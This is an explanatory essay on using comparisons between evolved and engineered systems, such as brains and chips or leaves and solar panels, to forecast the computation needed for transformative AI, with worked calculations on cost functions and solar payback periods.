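# Comparing Evolved and Engineered Machinery to Forecast AI

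## The question and the documents that raised it

Engineers and natural selection have solved many of the same problems. Leaves and solar panels both collect energy from sunlight, eyes and cameras both detect light, and kidneys and dialysis machines both clean blood. For any of these pairs, one can calculate the gap on some measure, such as the energy each system uses to do the same amount of work. Since about 2018, a few researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have collected comparisons like these. They are most interested in comparing the brain with the computer chip.

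Their reasoning starts from two suppositions. One is that engineered systems trail evolved systems that do the same job by a factor that forecasters can predict from other fields. The other is that someone has a fair estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Multiplying that estimate by the factor would then show roughly how much computation a machine needs to match a brain. If the brain did 1,000 units of computation a second, and engineered systems were usually ten times worse than evolved ones, the machine would need about 10,000 units a second.

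It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether a machine would need more or less computation than a brain to match it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog post, Scott Alexander gives a reason for each direction. Human designers might do better than the blind chance of evolution, in which case the machine could need less. But many biological processes are still far beyond human technology, which suggests that it would need more. This is why it is useful to compare a number of evolved and designed systems and see which usually perform better.

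### Terms

A forecaster who reasons this way is using a **reference class**, a set of past cases judged similar to a new one and used to forecast it. For example, a city can estimate how far over budget its new tram line will run from the overruns on thirty earlier lines. Here the past cases are solar panels, cameras and dialysis machines, and the new case is a machine built to do what a brain does.

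The ratios in these comparisons are large and the inputs rough, so people usually state the ratios in **orders of magnitude (OOM)**. One OOM is a factor of ten, half an OOM is a factor of about 3, and 2.5 OOM is a factor of about 300. Multiplying factors means adding their OOM, so a device that is 2 OOM worse than an organ for one reason and another 3 OOM worse for a separate reason is 5 OOM worse altogether, or 100,000 times worse. The **gap** between an engineered system and its natural counterpart is the number of OOM by which the engineered one is worse or better on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the same pair can have a large gap on one measure and none on another.

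A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7, and **FLOP/s** is the number of these done per second. In a 2020 report on the brain for Coefficient Giving, the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith put the V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000. A V100 running at full speed for a day performs roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reaches about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 4,000 times as fast as a V100. The brain's speed has to be estimated, and Carlsmith's estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

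**Transformative AI** is AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A program that handled customer-service calls well would be useful but fall far short of this. A program that could do most of the work of scientists, engineers and managers would probably qualify. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also describes the narrower idea of a transformative model, which is a single trained model that would have an effect this large if people ran many copies of it.

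### Christiano's document

The comparisons that entered the forecasting literature come mainly from a short online document by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Alexander copied its main table into the 2022 post with a caption crediting Christiano. The document is undated, but its most recent link is to an August 2018 news story about a very small flying robot, so Christiano was still adding to it that month or later.

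It reads like working notes. Christiano rounds freely, takes inputs from Wikipedia, popular science articles and product sheets, and labels guesses as guesses. For example, he calls his figure for the share of the liver that turns sugar into fat a "wild guess". Where the energy needed to make a machine is unknown, he converts the machine's price at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, so a $1,000 device counts as 20,000 kilowatt-hours. For living tissue, he counts mostly the energy in the fats and proteins that make it up.

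The sample covers artificial organs, solar power, chemical energy storage, computing, light detection, movement and manufacturing. Christiano chose cases where a machine and an organ do the same job and that job can be separated from everything else the organ does. He also explains why several organs are missing. Researchers do not understand many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them, and he worries that this may be true of exactly the hardest things biology does. The intestines are awkward because their function is hard to define. For many organs, a replacement 100 times less efficient than the original would be useless as a medical device, so nobody has invested in building one. He expects artificial lungs to be within a few orders of magnitude of real ones while running, but the summary table has no row for them.

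The table is reproduced here in full, with the natural counterpart added for each row.

| Engineered system | Natural counterpart | Measure | Gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
| Solar power | Plants | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar power | Plants | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver making fat | Payback period | 2 worse |
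| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Photodetector | Eye | Overall performance for a given power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Moving animals | Energy cost | 2 worse |

The payback period is the time a system must run to capture or store as much energy as it took to make. A solar panel that took two years' worth of its own output to manufacture has a payback period of two years. The payback period counts the energy used to build a system, while efficiency, in the solar row above, is only the share of incoming sunlight that the system turns into usable energy. Solar power can therefore be ahead of plants on efficiency and far behind them on payback period.

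Most rows of the table are based on a short calculation in the text, but the locomotion row corresponds to a list of things Christiano "would like to look at", with a few figures for drones, insects and a robot arm. Two other rows give smaller figures than the text, where the estimates are about 3 orders of magnitude for chemical energy storage and about 5 for manufacturing a V100.

Christiano estimates that human artifacts typically need 2 to 3 OOM more energy or mass (100 to 1,000 times as much) than their biological counterparts to reach the same level of performance. Manufacturing costs differ by a further 2 to 4 OOM (a factor of 100 to 10,000). He had expected a larger gap, and describes this one as "surprisingly small and surprisingly consistent". A forecast for AI would rely on the consistency, the constant-gap claim that engineered systems trail nature by about the same factor in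 most fields at any one time. He says the work still needs a better idea of how often the gap exceeds 3 OOM and a more serious attempt at a representative sample, "though it's hard to say what that means".

For organs, solar panels, chips and cameras, Christiano also briefly notes when the technology became practical and, where he could find figures, how much worse it was a few decades earlier. He guesses that the gap in computing has been closing by about one order of magnitude every five years.

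### The AI Impacts project

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and consequences of AI, planned a second project, mainly about how such gaps change over time. It published the plan, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, on 24 December 2019. The group proposed to collect problems that both engineers and evolution "would perform better on if they could", and listed 32 candidates. Many concern movement (flying, hovering, swimming, jumping) or the properties of materials, such as tensile strength, elasticity and heat insulation. Others overlap with Christiano's cases, among them pumping blood, breathing, detecting light, storing energy and extracting it from sunlight. The list leaves out thinking because the group hoped to apply its findings to intelligence.

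For each problem the group meant to find the best evolved solution and the best engineered one, with figures for their performance, and to trace the engineered figures back through time where it could. It would then put five questions to the data:

1. How long do engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match it, double it, triple it and so on?
2. What shape does the curve of engineers' progress have around the point where they first draw level?
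3. How efficient, per unit of energy or mass, are the first engineered solutions that match evolution's performance?
4. Once engineers have matched evolution in absolute performance, how long do they need to match or beat it in efficiency as well?
5. How similar in design are the first engineered solutions of equal quality to evolution's best?

The third and fourth questions separate performance from efficiency, which are easy to confuse. An aircraft may fly as far as a bird long before it can do so on as little fuel, and a machine might match a person at some mental task while using far more power than a brain. Christiano's table is mostly about the present size of the efficiency gap. The AI Impacts plan also covers the order in which engineers reach performance and efficiency, and the time between the two. The second question bears on whether progress is smooth or sudden as a technology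 passes the standard set by nature.

AI Impacts said that the more alike the answers turned out to be across different problems, the more strongly it would expect AI to fit the same pattern. It planned to publish the data so that others could check its conclusions.

The project's page still carries a notice that the work is in progress and has no results, but the group has published results for one of the 32 problems. AI Impacts (2020), dated 10 December, compares the energy efficiency of the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross with that of human-built aircraft. Ronny Fernandez did most of the work. The comparison now includes ten machines, from the Wright Flyer to a Boeing 747. The group chose its cases informally, looking for flyers likely to be efficient and for some variety.

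AI Impacts compared flyers on two measures, distance travelled per unit of energy and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. Its post *Flights of wonder* first reported that "Evolution mostly won". In October 2022 it added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, which changed the result on the measure that includes mass. The Zephyr beats the albatross on that measure by a factor of about 50. On distance alone, the butterfly still leads the Zephyr, the best of the machines, by a factor of roughly 200. AI Impacts' index of comparison pages lists twelve articles about single animals and aircraft and one that draws them together. All of them concern flight, and none covers the other 31 problems.

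### Cotra's forecast

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wanted an estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra used these comparisons in making one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked for the year in which an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and then when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would bring that amount within reach. For the first estimate she used what she called biological anchors, which are figures for the computation done by a brain each second, by a person growing up, and by all animals with neurons over the course of evolution. The comparison of evolved and engineered systems helped with one step, estimating the FLOP/s of a model that could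 do similar work to the brain, which Cotra set 1 OOM higher than the brain's. The project grew out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei, both technical advisers to the foundation, though Cotra presents the conclusions as her own. She posted the report for comment on 18 September 2020 and warned in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), that many of the numbers were still in flux. Her median date was about 2050, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, describes as no longer plausible.

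## When a comparison with nature is fair

An engineered system can perform worse than its natural counterpart because engineers haven't found as good a design, or because the comparison measures something they had little reason to minimize. A hospital machine that stands on the floor and plugs into the wall can weigh 50 kilograms without causing problems, but an organ that heavy would be fatal. Comparing the two by weight would show a large gap, much of which would have nothing to do with how good the engineers were.

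Cotra touched on the problem in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Solar panels beat leaves on one measure and trail them on another, so she said the comparison "depends on the metrics that you choose". For eyes and cameras, she counted the calories needed to make them, a unit that suits animals better than camera companies. A forecaster who can choose freely among such measures can get almost any gap between nature and engineering, so the choice needs a rule.

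One rule is to trust only measures on which evolution and engineers had a **shared cost function**. A cost function is the list of things that count against a design, with a weight for each. Energy, mass, money and lost offspring are all possible entries. Evolution and engineers share a cost function, for the purposes of a comparison, when four things are true:

1. The two systems do the same job.
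2. Evolution and engineers both pay for the inputs that the comparison measures.
3. They pay for those inputs in similar proportions.
4. Both were under strong pressure to do well on that measure.

A comparison that fails one of these conditions may still be informative, but some of its gap then comes from a difference in circumstances.

### The same job

Two systems can do the same job without working in the same way. Geckos cling to walls because the soles of their feet carry about 6.5 million fine hairs, which press so close to a surface that weak attractions between molecules hold the animal up. The hairs are made of keratin, the protein in fingernails, but engineers have made sticky materials on the same principle from carbon nanotubes and a plastic. Calcott (2014), in *Engineering and evolvability*, uses this case to argue that people can study what an evolved system can do without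 claiming that it is the best possible design, or even knowing why it evolved. Comparing the force that the foot and the synthetic material each hold therefore shows which is stickier. To learn whether evolution or the engineers did better work, one also has to know what each gave up to get that result, which the other three conditions address.

A comparison also has to start and finish at the same points for both systems. An electric motor might turn 90% of its electricity into movement, but if the power station turned only 40% of its fuel into electricity, then only 36% of the fuel's energy becomes movement. Muscles start from food, so 36% is the figure to compare with theirs. Christiano raises a similar problem when he compares fat storage in the liver with a process that uses electricity to make liquid fuel. He thinks electricity is more like ATP, the molecule that cells use directly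 for energy, than the sugar the liver starts from, and that his comparison is therefore unfair to the engineers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, objects more broadly. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts and asks whether we should therefore expect human-level AI once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. Neurons use energy to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors, and he considers the two too different to compare.

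The objection that evolved and engineered machines work differently seems too strong if it is meant to rule out measuring the gap between them. Once a machine does a task that a person also does, anyone can compare the watts each needs. The objection has more force against predicting the ratio before the machine exists. AI Impacts calculated how far birds and aircraft each travel on a unit of energy, but nobody could have derived the answer from the anatomy of a bird.

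### What evolution and engineers pay for

Food that an animal burns in its muscles cannot go to growth, repair or its young, so animals that waste less tend to leave more descendants. A feature's disadvantage to an animal can be measured by how many descendants the animal loses by having it. An organ has such a disadvantage because the body needs food to build, run and repair it. A heavy organ may also slow an animal when it is chased, and an organ that takes years to grow delays breeding.

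Evolved designs also have to meet requirements that few engineered ones face. Gavin Taylor, who has experience in biologically inspired engineering, listed several in a comment (2 January 2020) on the forum version of the project plan, AI Impacts (2019), *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions*. The chemistry of living things has to work at room temperature and with organic compounds. Many organisms have to assemble and copy themselves, and they are usually limited to the energy and materials they can collect.

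A mouse's eye grows inside another mouse, from whatever food the mother found nearby. A camera company can buy glass from a furnace that runs at over 1,000°C and metals from mines on several continents, and its cameras don't have to be able to make more cameras.

These requirements can distort a comparison in either direction. If an organ is heavier or uses more energy because it must build and repair itself, the machine's gap looks smaller than it would if evolution had faced only the engineers' narrower problem. On the other hand, engineers may win easily where a job calls for steel or high temperatures, but that shows little about how well they would do at a job that evolution and engineers can both do with the materials they have.

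Engineers' costs are mostly financial, and energy is often a small share of them. A V100 chip draws 300 watts, so running it day and night for a year takes about 2,600 kilowatt-hours. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $130, while the chip itself sells for around $10,000. Most of the money goes to things such as wages, equipment and research. A design change that cut the chip's cost by 5% but doubled its electricity use would save enough to pay for more than three years of the extra electricity.

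Engineers also design for qualities that measures of current performance leave out. Christiano suspects that chips are about an order of magnitude less efficient than they could be because their designers arrange the computation to make it easier to program. Calcott describes something similar in software, where engineers want a program to be useful now and easy to change later, without yet knowing what the changes will be. The time they spend making a program easy to change does not make it faster today.

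### A worked example

The condition about proportions is less obvious than the others, so a small calculation helps. Suppose a system uses energy e and material m, and performs equally well for every combination in which e × m equals a fixed number k. A copper cable behaves like this. If you double the copper in a cable of a given length, it wastes half as much electricity when carrying the same current, so the waste multiplied by the copper stays the same. The value of k depends on the technology, and a better one has a lower k because it needs less energy for the same material or less material for the same energy.

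A designer wants the cheapest combination. If a unit of energy costs pₑ and a unit of material costs pₘ, the total cost is pₑ·e + pₘ·m. Since m = k/e, this is the same as pₑ·e + pₘ·k/e. Using more energy raises the first term and lowers the second. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance, which calculus gives as the point where pₑ = pₘ·k/e². Rearranging gives

e = √(k·pₘ/pₑ)

and, by the same steps, m = √(k·pₑ/pₘ). The best design therefore depends on the ratio of the two prices as well as on the technology.

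In this example, evolution and a team of engineers have the same technology, with k = 100. An organism loses as many descendants by using a unit of material as by using a unit of energy. For the engineers, a unit of material costs 100 times as much as a unit of energy. The last row of the table shows a second team of engineers, who face the same prices as the first but have a worse technology.

| Designer | Price of material ÷ price of energy | k | Energy used | Material used |
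|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Engineers, same technology | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Engineers, worse technology | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

In the second row, the engineers know exactly as much about making cables as evolution does, but they use ten times as much energy, entirely because of prices. Someone who measured only energy would wrongly report that the engineers were 1 OOM worse, and someone who measured only material would wrongly report that they were 1 OOM better.

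The gap in the third row is partly real and partly an effect of different prices. At evolution's prices, these engineers would have used 100 units of energy and 100 of material, 1 OOM worse than evolution on each. At their own prices, they appear to be 2 OOM worse on energy and level on material.

For this kind of technology, the false gap in energy is half as many OOM as the difference in price ratios. A hundredfold difference in relative prices gives a false gap of 1 OOM, and a ten-thousandfold difference gives 2. The size of the effect depends on how easily a designer can replace one input with the other. If every system needed exactly one unit of material for each unit of energy, prices could not affect the design, and an energy-only measure would be accurate.

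Real prices seem to differ in the direction the example assumes, because energy is very cheap for engineers. Christiano puts the power of a human body at about 80 watts, or just under 2 kilowatt-hours a day, which is about ten cents' worth of electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Many animals, by contrast, spend most of their waking hours finding a day's food. We should therefore expect engineers to use energy freely when it saves them something else, and expect this to explain some of the gap on energy measures.

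Adding up the total cost does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide whose prices to use. If the price of energy is 1 for both sides, evolution's cable costs 20 at evolution's prices and the engineers' cable costs 101. At the engineers' prices, their cable costs 200 and evolution's costs 1,010. Each design costs about five times as much as the other at the other side's prices.

A better method is to measure both inputs and average the two gaps in OOM. In the second row of the table, the gaps are 1 worse and 1 better, which average to zero. In the third row, they are 2 worse and zero, which average to 1 worse, the correct answer. The method works here because the example has only two inputs and they trade off evenly. With real systems, it is hard to be sure we have found all the inputs, and we seldom know the right weights for the average.

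The false part of a gap does no harm to a reference-class forecast if it is the same in every field. If material is 100 times more expensive relative to energy for the makers of solar panels, cameras and computers alike, the same extra OOM will appear in the next case as in every past one, and a forecaster should leave it in. This depends on relative prices being similar across very different technologies, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. Still, critics need to do more than point out that evolution had to economize on other things besides the input being measured, because this is true in every case. They need to identify one that matters more in the new case than it did in the old ones.

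### Turning prices into energy

Manufacturing uses many more than two inputs, and Christiano combines them by converting their prices to energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. That rate is a little higher than the roughly $0.03 he gives as the price of oil or electricity at the point of generation.

He acknowledges that manufacturers usually spend only a minority of their money on energy, and that he counts only energy for the body. He still calls the conversion "probably the fairest way to do a comparison". He doesn't defend it further, but one reasonable defence is that an artifact's price includes the labour and machinery that went into it, which are real resources its makers were trying to save. If we counted only energy, a device that skilled workers spent a month building by hand would appear to have cost almost nothing.

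The drawback is that the two sides of the comparison include different things. Suppose a device sells for $1,000, and $100 of this paid for energy, counting every stage from the mine to the factory. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, the device took 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make. Converting the whole price gives 20,000 kilowatt-hours, which overstates the energy by a factor of ten, or 1 OOM, and makes the natural counterpart look better by the same amount.

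Christiano estimates that the conversion from price to energy might overstate the efficiency of evolution by up to about an order of magnitude. If manufacturers buy energy at $0.05, the error is one divided by energy's share of the price, so his limit is about right for products where energy makes up at least a tenth of the price. If the share were 3%, the conversion would overstate the energy by a factor of 33, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. That error matters little when the gap is 6 orders of magnitude, as it is in some of Christiano's manufacturing estimates, but it could account for most of a gap of 2 orders of magnitude.

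Counting only the food energy an organ uses also makes the gap look larger, because it leaves out the time the organ takes to grow and the scarce minerals it needs.

The conversion also makes the gap depend on things that have nothing to do with engineering. If a shortage doubles the price of a chip, the gap between chip and brain grows by 0.3 OOM, even though the factory uses no more energy. Christiano corrects for some of this by excluding research costs from the price of chips and by reducing the gap for dialysis machines partly because their price includes licences and patents.

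The cable example shows that the conversion can produce a false gap even when all of the body's costs are counted. At their own prices, the engineers spend the equivalent of 200 units of energy on their cable, and evolution spends the equivalent of 20 on its cable. The conversion would make the engineers look 1 OOM worse, although the technology is identical. Christiano raises this difficulty when he discusses solar power, noting that the relative prices of inputs differ enormously between plants and people, and that "it may not be coherent to use energy as a common denominator".

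### Strong pressure

Evolved and engineered designs may both benefit from using less of an input, yet neither may be optimized much for doing so. Taylor makes this point about evolution in his comment on the AI Impacts plan. Organisms evolve to survive and reproduce, not to maximize any single measure of performance, so he expects few evolved designs to be the best possible on a given measure unless there was strong pressure for it.

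One rough sign of strong pressure is that an input takes up a large share of the budget. By Christiano's figures, the brain uses about 20 of the body's 80 watts. A mutation that cut the brain's consumption by 10%, with no loss of ability, would save 2.5% of all the energy the person needs. A 10% cut in a gland that runs on a tenth of a watt would save only about one part in 8,000. Natural selection would be much more likely to preserve the saving in the brain. The same check applies to engineers. Drone designers pay closer attention to weight than washing machine designers do, because every gram shortens a drone's flight.

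Engineered machinery can lag behind nature because engineers have had little time or because they have had little reason to improve it, and a forecaster should treat these cases differently. Filan asked Cotra how nature could do better than people, who are much smarter than a random process. She answered that evolution had billions of years to work on eyes, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred. A forecaster would want to include a gap caused by lack of time, because it is a real gap in skill and the designers of AI have not had long either. But a gap that exists because nobody was trying is a poor guide to AI, since AI companies spend heavily on computation and have good reason to use less of it. Including such gaps will tend to make AI look further behind the brain than it is.

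Even strong pressure acts only on the designs that already exist. Calcott discusses the biologist Neil Shubin's comparison of the human body to a Volkswagen Beetle modified to reach 150 miles per hour. The Beetle began as a cheap car for ordinary families, and people can improve it only so far before something breaks. Humans descend from fish, and Shubin attributes hernias and hiccups to the same sort of limit.

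Calcott argues that programming is close to what François Jacob called tinkering in his influential 1977 article on evolution, *Evolution and Tinkering*. Programmers rarely rewrite a large program, and usually alter the previous version without knowing what later versions will need. Software can even contain useless leftover parts, as bodies do. Jacob, by contrast, described engineers as starting afresh with the right materials and a clear plan. If Calcott is right, the difference between evolution and engineering depends on the kind of engineering, and is smaller for computer programs than for bridges.

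### Absolute performance and performance per unit of cost

The four conditions apply to measures of efficiency. Measures of absolute performance, such as top speed or maximum height, don't account for the resources a system uses. A cheetah can run at about 100 kilometres per hour and a high-speed train travels at 300, but the train draws megawatts from an overhead line. Differences in absolute performance therefore partly reflect differences in resource use. An animal that is already faster than its prey would gain little from being three times faster, and would need more food.

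Taylor expects measures of efficiency to favour biology and measures of performance to favour engineering. In his experience, biology is usually the best place to look for efficient designs, because resources are scarce in most environments. Within biology, he finds high performance mainly in microscopic structures, which he thinks probably still outperform engineered ones in many areas.

Christiano compares systems at the same level of performance, which prevents a machine from scoring well merely because it is large. Few machines exactly match the performance of their natural counterparts, so he sometimes has to scale one of the two up. For example, he puts the brain at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and a V100 at 50 trillion, so he compares the cost of one brain with that of twenty V100s.

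Scaling in this way works when performance adds up. Twenty lamps give twenty times as much light as one, but twenty cars go no faster than one. For movement, the comparison has to account for speed in some other way, because air resistance grows with the square of speed. A vehicle going twice as fast uses about four times as much energy per kilometre to overcome it. An aircraft that flies ten times as fast as a bird of the same size and uses ten times as much energy per kilometre may therefore be the better design for its speed.

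## Leaves and solar panels

In Christiano's table, solar panels are 1 OOM better than plants on efficiency and 4 OOM worse on payback period. Measured figures give roughly the same efficiency gap but a smaller payback gap, between 2 and 3 OOM for the fastest-growing plants and little more than 1 OOM for the sunlit leaves of forest trees.

### Converting sunlight

Commercial silicon panels now turn just under 25% of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, up from about 17% ten years ago, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a regular survey from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany. The average panel is a little less efficient than the best. Silicon panels from the ten largest makers averaged 22.0% in late 2024, according to the survey's 2025 edition.

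Physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to converting about 32% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Silicon lets the lowest-energy light pass through and loses the excess energy of high-energy light as heat. The best laboratory silicon cell has reached 27.9%. Engineers can get past the 32% limit by stacking materials that absorb different colours, and Fraunhofer ISE (2026) built a complete panel of this kind with an efficiency of 34.2%.

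A leaf loses much more along the way. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, followed 100 units of sunlight through a healthy leaf at 30°C and subtracted the smallest possible loss at each step, for both C3 and C4 plants. C3 plants, which include wheat, rice and soybeans, capture carbon dioxide directly from the air inside the leaf. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first pump it into a few specialized cells, where it becomes much more concentrated.

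| Energy left after each loss | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100 | 100 |
| Light of unusable colours | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Reflection, and light that passes through | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Excess energy of blue and green light | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Thermodynamic limit | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Making sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

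Leaves lose the most energy at the first step, because they use only visible light, which carries about half the energy in sunlight. They also reflect or transmit about a tenth of that light. A blue photon (a particle of light) carries 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll loses the extra as heat almost at once, so every photon gives the plant only as much energy as a red one. Thermodynamics limits the plant to using about 63% of a red photon's energy for chemical work.

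A C3 plant needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar, and the sugar holds a little over half of the energy those photons make available. A C4 plant needs twelve, because pumping carbon dioxide also takes energy.

C4 plants make up for this loss at the next step. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes picks up oxygen instead. The plant then spends energy and releases carbon dioxide to reverse this reaction. Through this process, called photorespiration, C3 plants lose about half of the energy they had left. C4 plants concentrate carbon dioxide around Rubisco, so it rarely picks up oxygen. Finally, all plants burn some of their sugar to grow and maintain themselves. Zhu and colleagues assumed 30%, the low end of the 30% to 60% range found in major crops.

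Real crops fall well short of 4.6% and 6.0%, partly because leaves use a smaller share of the light they absorb as it gets brighter. A leaf can use more than 80% of the photons it absorbs in dim light, but may use only 25% at half of full sunlight and less than 10% in full sunlight. A field also has bare ground between the young plants in spring and dying leaves before harvest. Yin and Struik (2015), in *Constraints to the potential efficiency of converting solar radiation into phytoenergy*, estimated that this incomplete cover loses 20% to 25% of the season's energy. They also estimated that well-managed C3 crops convert about 2.2% of sunlight over a growing season, and well-managed C4 crops about 3.0%. Typical crops convert 1% or less.

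These percentages depend heavily on which light and which plant matter one counts. Zhu and colleagues report on a soybean crop in Illinois that converted 3.2% of the visible light it intercepted into plant matter, or about 1.5% if one counts the full spectrum of sunlight. The crop missed some of the light and put only 60% of its energy into the beans, so about 0.8% of the season's sunlight ended up in the harvest.

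*Thermodynamics of primary photosynthesis* gives an efficiency of 35% for making sugar and oxygen using eight red photons, and concludes that "it may be difficult to improve on evolution". This figure excludes light the leaf cannot absorb, photons it wastes in bright sun and sugar it burns to stay alive. The central chemistry of photosynthesis is therefore close to its limit, even though the plant as a whole converts little of the sunlight it receives.

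### Comparing electricity with sugar

A panel's rated efficiency measures the electricity it produces at a moment of strong sunshine. A crop's efficiency measures the energy stored in plant matter over a season, after the plant has met its own needs. Blankenship, Tiede, Barber and colleagues tried to remove this difference in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (*Science*, 2011) by comparing crops with panels that also store their energy. The panels power an electrolyser, a machine that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Splitting water is a close match to photosynthesis because it takes almost exactly as much energy per electron moved as making sugar from water and carbon dioxide.

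Panels of the time were rated at about 18% efficiency and averaged about 95% of that over a year. Electrolysers were up to 80% efficient, so the combination stored about 0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 14%, of the sunlight as hydrogen. A mismatch between the panels' voltage and the voltage the electrolyser needs could reduce this by 20% to 30%, to 10% or 11%.

Crops usually stored no more than 1% of a year's sunlight, so the panels were ahead by a factor of 10 or slightly more. During their fastest growth, however, C3 plants reached 3.5% and C4 plants 4.3%, within a factor of 2 or 3 of the lower estimate for panels. The annual figure is lower partly because most crops collect energy for only part of the year, while panels also work in winter.

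The same calculation with a 25% panel gives 19%, or 13% to 15% with the voltage losses. Panels are now 1.1 to 1.3 OOM more efficient than an ordinary crop at storing a year's sunlight as fuel. If electricity counts as the final product, a 25% panel is about 1 OOM more efficient than well-managed crops and 1.4 OOM more efficient than a crop that converts 1%. The 1 OOM in Christiano's table is much closer to these figures than his text, which describes panels as only "a little bit more efficient" than photosynthesis.

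Blankenship and colleagues left out land, water, capital and maintenance, and warned that the most efficient technology might not be the best choice in a given place. They also noted that panels cannot reproduce.

### The payback calculation

Christiano puts the price of a large solar farm at about $1 for each watt it can produce in full sun. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, which a one-watt panel takes 20,000 hours of full sun to produce. With the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, the panel pays for itself in 4,000 days, or about 11 years. Christiano compares this with the doubling time of the fastest-growing water plants, which he gives as about half a day. The solar panel's payback time is 8,000 times as long, a difference of 3.9 OOM.

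Researchers have measured the energy needed to make panels, so there is no need to estimate it from the price. Fraunhofer ISE compares the energy used in making a solar power system with the system's output. Philipps and Warmuth put the energy payback period at about one year, depending on location. For a rooftop system with Chinese-made panels, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives a range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada.

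The one-year figure includes an adjustment that favours the panels. Fraunhofer ISE measures the energy used in manufacturing as fuel, and counts each unit of solar electricity as the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce it. In its comparison of payback periods over time, it assumes that power stations turn 35% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so one unit of solar electricity counts as almost three units of fuel. This is reasonable if panel factories run mostly on electricity, since the panels could then replace the power stations that supply the factories. Without the adjustment, a one-year payback period would become 2.9 years.

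Under the same assumptions, Christiano's use of prices overstated the energy needed to make the system by a factor of between 5 and 6, which is within the error of up to 1 OOM that he allowed for. In a sunny place, a panel rated at one watt produces about 1.25 kilowatt-hours a year. A power station would need about 3.6 kilowatt-hours of fuel to generate that much electricity. With a payback period of one year, making the system must therefore take about 3.6 kilowatt-hours of fuel per watt, compared with the 20 that Christiano derived from its price.

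His figure for plants was also too favourable. The fastest-growing flowering plant in a comparison of 25 strains was *Wolffia microscopica*, a tiny floating plant in the duckweed family, which doubled in 29.3 hours in the laboratory. The fastest of 40 duckweed strains from Iran took about 27 hours. Some researchers report a doubling time of less than a day for *Wolffia*, but that could still be longer than half a day.

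A payback period is also longer than a doubling time, because new tissue begins collecting energy as soon as it forms. A plant that puts all its energy into growth doubles in about 0.69 of its payback period (the natural logarithm of 2). A doubling time of 29.3 hours therefore implies a payback period of about 42 hours, or 1.8 days.

Biologists have measured the payback periods of individual leaves too. In *Construction costs, chemical composition and payback time of high- and low-irradiance leaves*, Poorter, Pepin and colleagues (2006) calculated how long a leaf takes to supply as much sugar as the plant used to make it. Leaves in bright growth cabinets took 2 to 4 days. In a Swiss forest, leaves at the top of mature trees took 15 to 20 days, and the most shaded leaves lower down took 20 to 80 days.

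| Panel's payback period | Plant's payback period | Panel's gap (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 days, from its price | 0.5 days, Christiano's figure | 3.9 worse |
| 1 year | 1.8 days, fastest duckweed | 2.3 worse |
| 2.9 years, counting electricity as equal to fuel | 1.8 days, fastest duckweed | 2.8 worse |
| 1 year | 2–4 days, leaves in bright growth cabinets | 2.0–2.3 worse |
| 1 year | 15–20 days, sunlit leaves of forest trees | 1.3–1.4 worse |

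The duckweed rows give the fairest comparison because they cover the whole plant, just as the solar figures include the frame and wiring as well as the cells. The figures for tree leaves exclude the wood and roots that support them, so the gap for a whole tree would be smaller still. About 1 OOM of the fall from 3.9 to 2.3 OOM comes from replacing the panel's price-based figure with the measured one year, and about 0.4 comes from replacing the half-day doubling time with 29.3 hours. The rest comes from converting that doubling time into a payback period.

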